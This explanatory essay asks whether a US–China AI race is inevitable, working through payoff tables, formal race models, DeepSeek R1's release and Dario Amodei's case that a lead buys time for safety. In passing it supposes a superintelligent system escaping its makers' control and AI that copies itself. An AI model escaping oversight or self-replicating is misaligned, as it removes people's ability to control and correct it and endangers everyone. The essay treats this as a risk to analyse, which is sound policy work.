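# Is an AI race between the United States and China inevitable, and what would change it?

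## What it means to call the race inevitable

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI, puts the two countries far ahead of all others. American officials often describe the competition as something to win. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" in September 2026, two days after the head of one American AI company had published a plea for a joint slowdown with China. Many people also call the race inevitable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, disputes their reasoning, which it summarizes as the belief that if we don't build it, they will.

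The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu. These companies compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. Their most advanced products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. In March 2026 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* placed four American companies and two Chinese ones in the top tier of a ranking in which people vote on models' answers. According to the German broadcaster DW, China's lag had shrunk from as much as five years to a few months by mid-2026.

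Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, matters because models have steadily performed better as developers have used more of it. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes even more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns roughly a quarter of the total. Chips are physical goods that few factories can make, so a government can restrict them, and perhaps count them, far more easily than ideas or code.

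### Three claims in one word

Calling the race inevitable combines three separate claims: that the two countries will compete, that competition will make them cut back on safety, and that no agreement or policy could change this.

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China will compete in AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. Liang (2026) rejects the racing metaphor in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, but still takes rivalry for granted and asks whether the two powers can compete and cooperate at once.

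Rivalry between the United States and China does not by itself determine how much care they take with safety. Airlines, for example, compete hard on fares and routes while following common safety rules. The worry in AI is that testing a model, or holding it back until its developers understand it, takes time that a close rival may use to pass them. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would without a close rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would take time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

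In 2026, rivalry with China delayed an American AI safety measure without preventing one. In May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony because he worried it could weaken America's advantage, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). His decision closely fits what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every government professes support for responsible AI but puts off concrete limits for fear of falling behind. Yet within weeks Trump signed an order aimed at cybersecurity risks from powerful new models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported. That order may have been easier to accept because secure computers are also an advantage against China. A measure that only slowed American developers would be a harder test of whether regulation can survive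 the rivalry.

The claim that nothing could change this is the strongest of the three and needs a separate argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes its advocates as holding that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, could bring decisive military superiority, so a race is inevitable and hopes of cooperation are dangerously naive. The paper rejects this view and calls such a race self-defeating. Even if competition, left alone, leads both countries to cut safety, it does not follow that they must, because a treaty, a scare in both countries or a policy change in either one might alter what each stands to gain. But no authority can impose rules on the two states as an aviation regulator does on airlines, so any agreement would last only if both found it worth keeping.

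### What kind of race

How far competition presses on safety depends on what sort of contest it is, and the word "race" covers at least three.

One kind of race ends when one side wins. In AI, this would mean a crash programme to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most cognitive work, on the assumption that the loser would never catch up. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended such a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

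An arms race has no set end point. Each side adds weapons because the other has, and their relative strength at any moment is what counts. Two militaries would be in an arms race if each kept building AI tools to break into the other's networks and cited the other's latest tool as the reason.

Commercial rivalry is also open-ended, but several competitors can prosper at once. Alibaba gives away models hoping to sell cloud services, while OpenAI sells access to models it keeps to itself, and a customer who leaves this year may return next year. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, thinks most of the real competition is of this kind. In Graylin's view, the outcome depends on how widely an economy adopts AI, and top test scores matter little.

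A country that pauses for six months to make a model safer loses some sales in a commercial rivalry. In an arms race, it is more exposed until it catches up. If the race has a finish line and the rival is five months behind, the country that pauses may lose everything. The case for inevitability therefore depends heavily on there being a finish line, and politicians are not consistent about whether one exists. *JUST IN* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that two members of Congress called the contest an "indefinite race" in June 2026.

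The two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist, described American developers as nearly obsessed with AGI and China as focused mainly on using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. David Edelman, a former White House official, doubted on the same podcast that anyone would know when AGI had arrived.

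### Why a finish line would matter

The idea of a finish line rests on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its owner could impose its will on every rival. The argument has two steps. First, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so progress speeds up and a developer who starts this process a few months early quickly pulls away. Second, the leading country turns its superior AI into power. Rendall and colleagues collect strategists' fears, including AI that finds an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or that designs a missile defence able to stop every missile. Either could leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to retaliate.

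If both steps hold, coming second is almost as bad as losing a war. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* follows the argument to its conclusion, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but keep developing it because each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Both steps are open to doubt. Spies may steal a model, or rivals may copy its methods, before the lead has grown. Factories, procurement and military testing move slowly however capable the software is; Graylin notes that accreditation for American national security work can take more than a year. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays that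 differ on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities more widely available.

Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since four years would be an enormous lead if AI were improving itself every month. The value of a lead depends on whether the leader advances faster than its methods leak to rivals, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Being first would also win nothing if the new system escaped its makers' control, because the country that built it would lose along with everyone else.

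A government that believes AI will give its rival a decisive advantage has a reason to race, even if that belief is wrong.

### Two games and a dilemma

The argument for inevitability is usually stated in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the AI version, the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

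| Prisoner's dilemma | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, because its payoffs are the same. So both race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

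The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others goes for the stag, and one who doubts them settles for a hare. To turn the first table into a stag hunt it is enough to make racing more dangerous. Take two points from both countries in every cell where either of them races, since a disaster caused by one would hurt both:

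| Stag hunt | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country now does best by being careful if the other is careful (6 rather than 5), but still does best by racing if the other races (3 rather than 1). Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on how much the countries trust each other. If the United States believes that China will be careful with probability q, its average payoff is 6q + 1(1 − q) from being careful and 5q + 3(1 − q) from racing. Being careful is better only when q is above two thirds. A country can therefore prefer mutual care to every other outcome and still race because it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful.

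Much of the dispute is about which table fits. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the answer depends on whether the danger of hurrying outweighs the extra gain from it. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, favour the stag hunt because one country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for others. That is right about software that anyone can download, but less convincing about military superiority, which two rivals cannot both have.

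Graylin objects to the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason, arguing that Washington and Beijing can talk, watch each other and face the same choice again. Repetition makes cooperation easier because each side can punish a betrayal in the next round. But if one side gained a decisive advantage, there would be no next round, so the objection is only as strong as the argument that neither side can gain one.

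The security dilemma explains how states that want only safety can come to distrust each other. One state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, and the rival responds in kind. AI fits this pattern well because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for attackers. Washington presents its limits on chip sales as protection, but an analyst whom Forlini quotes says that China's president, Xi Jinping, sees recent American moves as an effort to contain Chinese technology. Many in China saw the American calls for a slowdown the same way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American talk of a race takes hold.

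### What could change the dynamic

Five things could alter the payoffs or the trust between the two countries.

How much care each country takes depends partly on the size of the lead. A country well ahead can slow down to work on safety and stay in front, while the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two are nearly level, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. But a long lead may make the country behind more reckless.

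Evidence of danger can move the countries from the first table to the second, but only if both accept it. If an accident convinces the United States but not China, China still does better by racing, whatever the United States does. The United States expects this, so it does better by racing too.

A government's beliefs about its rival determine the value of q in the second table. Those beliefs can be wrong for years, and acting on a false belief may make it true.

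Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, reduces that guesswork. It might be enough by itself in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if a cheater is penalized when caught, or is at least caught early enough for the other side to respond before losing much.

Both tables treat each country as a single player, which leaves out domestic politics. Edelman thinks policymakers in Washington use the race partly to justify, after the fact, policies that have other motives. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. American towns are also resisting the data centres that house the chips. If enough of them succeed, American development could slow without any agreement with Beijing.

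## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model and its successors

In the two tables above, each country can only race or be careful. Real developers can cut safety by a little or a lot, and *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, includes that choice. It appeared in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. Most later models build on it or react to it.

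### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

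A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any rival that keeps all of its own. If µ is 10, precautions seldom decide who wins.

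Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### What a lead pays for

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − d. It can overtake in this way, and its payoff is then just under s − d, its own chance of success. Or it can stay behind, and then it receives 1 − e whenever the leader succeeds, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Staying behind is at least as good when

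s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of d/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

If enmity is 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses safety of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. A lead of 0.5 or more allows the leader to choose complete safety. A team with a lead of only 0.1 cannot be more careful, because the second team would then have reason to overtake it. If the leader chose safety of 0.5, for example, the second team could win with safety of just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.25 for staying behind.

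Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the team with a lead of 0.1 could double its safety to 0.4.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that a lead provides time to work on safety. But a real leader could instead use its lead to get further ahead, which the model doesn't allow. A lead of 0.1 in the model is the amount of capability that a rival can make up by giving up 0.1 of safety, not a number of months or points on a test. Nobody has measured this tradeoff for real AI systems.

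### Rivals, enmity and what each team knows

The authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research in 2013.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing increases its expected payoff by se, so the reduction gains it εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so less capable teams take more risk.

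With µ at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 83% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in every setting, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

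Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly level cut safety almost to nothing, because the smallest cut would decide the race. Teams that know nothing cannot tell a close race from an easy one, so they choose a moderate level of safety for both. But at lower enmity, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the first column, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to slow down.

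Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They say less about whether a team might hold back out of self-interest. At the highest level of enmity in their model, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's win. In several later models, a disaster can be worse than losing even for bitter rivals.

### From a dilemma to a stag hunt and beyond

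Abraham and colleagues weigh the benefit of hurrying to build AGI against the danger. The first country to build it receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. Two countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The two governments are then in a prisoner's dilemma if both put c at 1, and in a stag hunt if both put it at 3.

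The table shows this change and a further one. It starts from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who in *Against racing to AGI* present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table adds a possible catastrophe that would take 10 points from each country. Each country that races raises the probability of catastrophe by p, so each country's expected payoff falls by 10p if one races and by 20p if both do. The payoffs shown are for the United States, and China's mirror them.

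| | p = 0 | p = 5% | p = 15% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Only China races | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Neither wants to race |

When p is 5 per cent, the United States does better by racing, whether China is careful (3.5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than −0.5). At 15 per cent, it does better by being careful if China is careful (3 rather than 2.5), but by racing if China races (−1 rather than −1.5). At 25 per cent, it does better by being careful whatever China does. These changes happen when p passes 10 and 20 per cent. If the catastrophe subtracted 100 points instead of 10, they would happen at 1 and 2 per cent.

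*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule for the first of these changes. Let W be the value of winning and D the loss from catastrophe, and count a mutual pause as zero. A country that builds alone, with a probability P of catastrophe, has an expected payoff of (1 − P)W − PD, which is negative when P exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when P is above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The rule does not depend on how bad losing would be, since nobody loses if both pause. Fear of losing still matters in practice, because it raises the level of trust each side needs before it dares to pause.

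Where the risk is very low, there may be no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 points each, multiplied by the probability that they avoid ruin from the risk they have built up. Two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones until that risk passes about 13 per cent. So someone who thinks the danger is negligible can favour the race without believing that anyone has been forced into it.

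### When the rival is already racing

The last column of the table assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one, which is disputed. If the second racer adds no danger, then against a racing China the United States gets 2 − 10p by racing and 0 − 10p by being careful. Racing is then better by 2 points however large p is, because the danger is the same either way.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a full model around this cancellation. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would strike both. Making the catastrophe worse widens the suicide region described earlier, where both deploy at an expected loss, without making either player wait. Accidents short of total ruin do not deter them either, because the prize remains. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for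 the damage and having the winner share the prize.

Tan's result need not contradict that of Abraham and colleagues, because they ask different questions. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries that have not yet chosen could both choose caution. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and asks whether to stop. Racing is also the best response to a racing rival in a stag hunt, so Tan's result mainly explains why a race is hard to leave once it has begun. It cannot show that the race had to begin, or that the rival would continue if offered a joint halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to do so, and add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

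An important disagreement is therefore whether restraint by one country alone lowers the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racer is enough to cause the full harm, and they list the alternative as future work. In the LessWrong essay's basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and a country whose rival is racing will pause only if catastrophe is certain. Its author notes that this changes if the loser's AI can cause one too. That seems plausible for systems that can copy themselves or help people make weapons, but less so if the first superintelligence could prevent any others.

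### When a moratorium pays

Roussel and colleagues arrive at the same third game in a different way. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then safe. Pausing therefore lowers the danger even when the other side races, and the cancellation does not occur.

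The main variable is C, the harm from a catastrophe, measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C when two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the paper's scale). If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which the authors call the Trust world. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

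If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up then has less effect on who wins. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers the thresholds. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach therefore makes a moratorium harder to keep, even if nothing else has changed.

In this model, a lead makes the leader more careful but can remove the follower's reason to agree to a pause. Suppose that both states put C at 2, and that one is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does. The rival races because it has little hope of winning otherwise, and it would join a pause only if C were above 3.6. This case is called Subversion. If the two states were equal and still put C at 2, both would prefer a mutual pause. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a longer lead always makes the race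 safer, because the second team stops trying to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is getting closer because the perceived harm from losing control is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments later founded. This is good evidence of growing concern, but much weaker evidence of how Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, since a government gives up little by signing a declaration.

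### Pacing over time

In most of these models each side decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while each watches the other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

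Pacing in this model means that both firms advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety allows. Whether they can keep it up depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

| Hazard | What self-interest supports |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing from a level start |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while constant racing by both breaks down |

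The two cutoffs are a firm's losses from slowing down with its rival and from slowing down alone. If both firms slow from 1 to g, each loses growth from its own work but suffers less from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up less growth to stay safe. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, though the firms may still end up racing in the range between the cutoffs.

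Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. One difference would be the size of β. In a contest over relative power, one side's gain is nearly the other's loss, so α and β are almost equal and the lower cutoff is close to zero. Two such rivals gain almost nothing if both race, so even a slight danger would make pacing possible. But the upper cutoff does not change, so they could also remain stuck in a race.

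The strategy that supports pacing might be hard for a government to accept, because a firm that is ahead may have to hold back until the other draws level. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader does better to keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Under these assumptions, restraint is easier to start early.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival sees it. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that its rival's later response will not undo. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short. With the values above, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, a hazard of 0.75 allows a delay of up to about 0.27 units of the model's time, and a hazard of 0.9 allows about 0.61. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. They suggest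 that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rival does, but if they cannot observe each other well, each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

Knowing about a rival is dangerous in the 2013 model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's, because only in the later model can competitors respond to each other's choices. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response keeps both of them slow. The United States and China can watch and respond to each other over years, which is closer to the later model, unless one of them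 could win outright before the other noticed.

### When acceleration by all is the only equilibrium

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, comes nearest to a proof that the race cannot stop. The paper compares AI with working hours, which have fallen far less than Keynes expected although productivity has risen several times over. Dasdan traces both to the same kind of trap and defines it by five conditions:

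1. Several independent actors each control their own choices.
2. Each either restrains itself or pushes ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
3. Pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pushed ahead.
5. Agreements to hold back are hard to enforce.

If the third and fourth conditions hold, the only equilibrium of a single round is for every actor to accelerate, although all of them would be better off if they all held back. The proof is sound, and Dasdan has had a computer check it. It is short because the third condition already assumes that each actor prefers to accelerate in every circumstance. In the payoff table above, that is true only when p is below 10 per cent. Dasdan argues that the condition is plausible for frontier AI but does not claim to have established it. He cites Katzke and Futerman (2025), who see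 a trust problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

Earlier versions of the paper included the trap's persistence among the theorem's conclusions. A corrected version of November 2026 makes it a hypothesis and adds a result on repeated play that shows how the actors could escape. In this result, all actors hold back until someone detects cheating, and then all accelerate for good. The arrangement holds if (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for every actor, where G is what the actor gains by cheating once, v is what it loses in each later round if cooperation ends, ψ is the chance that the others detect the cheating, and δ is the weight the actor gives to the next round compared with this one.

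In the table's first column, a player gains 1 point by cheating (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point a round if cooperation breaks down (2 instead of 3). If the others always detect cheating, cooperation holds as long as δ is at least 0.5. If they detect it only one time in four, δ must be at least 0.8. Two rivals in a true prisoner's dilemma can therefore keep an agreement if they are patient enough and detect cheating often enough.

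In the repeated model of Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. A higher chance of that lowers the discount factor δ and makes cooperation harder to sustain. If governments believed AGI was only a year or two away, an agreement between them would therefore be weaker, even if they both feared AGI.

### What the models leave open

Rivalry alone does not produce a race in any of these models. There must also be a low enough perceived risk, a large enough prize for coming first, or a rival that will race regardless. Calling the race inevitable means estimating these factors, which the models cannot do, and predicting that they will not change.

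Expert opinion does not settle them either. Roussel and colleagues put the usual median forecast for human extinction at around 5 per cent, and report that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Differences of this size are enough to change which game the payoff table describes. The researchers' estimates also matter less than those of the few people who make the decisions, who may value the prize in ways a survey of experts would not reveal. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to want it soon.

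Each country also contains more than one player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president plays a second game at home, over a four-year term, which may reward choices that harm the country later. Companies also fear their domestic rivals. Washington and Beijing could be in a stag hunt while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. An agreement between the two governments would then work only if each could also restrain its own companies.

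## DeepSeek R1 and the argument that a lead pays for safety

At the start of 2025, many Americans who followed AI believed their country was far ahead of China. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, made them doubt it. Within three weeks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for widening the American lead so that the United States could be careful without falling behind.

### What DeepSeek released

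On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. *Reflections on DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025), a commentary from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ranked it with OpenAI's o1, then among the best models in the world. DeepSeek charged developers far less than its American competitors did. It also made R1 open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

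DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had announced a few weeks before. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature* by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes a first version that reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the researchers collected thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Next, they trained the model on selected examples of both reasoning and ordinary writing. A last round of reinforcement learning was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

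Public attention focused on a cost of about 6 million dollars, which covered the computing time for training V3 but not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. Many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei objected to the comparison in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published later that month. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions to train, and that DeepSeek's model was close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching a 30-million-dollar model seven to ten months later would cost roughly 9 to 13 million. DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of about two, which is impressive but far less than the factor of several hundred suggested by the comparison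 with billions.

DeepSeek had not confirmed how many chips it owned. Amodei, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of three kinds. He assumed it had obtained roughly 10,000 H100s, the standard chip in American data centres, through smugglers or a shell company. Nvidia had designed the second kind, the H800, with slower links between chips to comply with the American export controls of 2022, and sold it to China until new rules banned those sales in 2023. The third, the H20, was still legal to export. It is poorly suited to training a model from scratch but good at running one, which makes it useful for reinforcement learning, where a model must produce many trial answers.

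DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and the news unsettled American stock markets, NBC DFW reported. People had believed that America had a large lead because of its money and chips, but R1 was evidence that a good Chinese team could stay within a year of the frontier with less of both. Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company that could too. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, while Amodei thought they had become more important than ever.

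### The case for a two-year lead

Jordan Schneider (2025), host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, published an interview with Amodei on 5 February 2025. Schneider asked how Amodei had come to support export controls after warning about racing for years.

Amodei began with a scenario in which two countries are level at every stage of AI development. He argued that AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that it makes sense for each of them to keep developing it. He applied the same reasoning to American politics, where opponents of AI safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if American developers slowed down, and he called their argument "absolutely correct".

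In his view, competition among American companies is different because one law can bind them all. If Congress requires a safety test, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic must all run it, and each knows that the others are running it too. Even the threat of a law helps, since a careless company invites regulation when a competitor is visibly more careful. Nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. Amodei compared their situation to the one Thomas Hobbes described, in which people live without a common authority. Two long-standing adversaries with very different systems of government will therefore, "by default", race to build AI as fast as they can.

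A country can escape this position by being well ahead. Amodei favoured export controls because they hold the rival back, whereas speeding up to gain a lead leaves less time to be careful. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He called this his best guess and said it might prove futile. He also thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve, and hoped the United States would use it to negotiate some form of international governance from a position of strength.

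He thought that only a convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilization might change both governments' minds. The arguments available in 2025 worried him, but they were far too weak to persuade two superpowers to pause. Without better evidence, he could imagine treaties making AI perhaps 10 per cent safer, which he considered worth having. He told people who wanted a pause that they should first produce that evidence.

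"By default" is a weaker claim than "inevitably". In terms of the payoff tables, Amodei thought that both governments saw too little danger to leave the prisoner's dilemma, but that evidence might change their minds. His inference from the lack of a common law to a race is also weaker than it sounds, because in Dasdan's result on repeated play, players can cooperate without an authority above them.

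Others had linked a lead with caution before Amodei. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety. The idea has since become company policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that in a close race companies will release models with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

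### Rivals at home

The United States would have the lead, but individual companies would decide how to use it. Suppose one American developer is two years ahead of the best Chinese company and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops for six months to work on safety, it will still be 18 months ahead of China, but four months behind the competitor. Unless a domestic law or agreement makes the competitor stop too, the developer can stop for only two months before the competitor catches up, however far behind China is.

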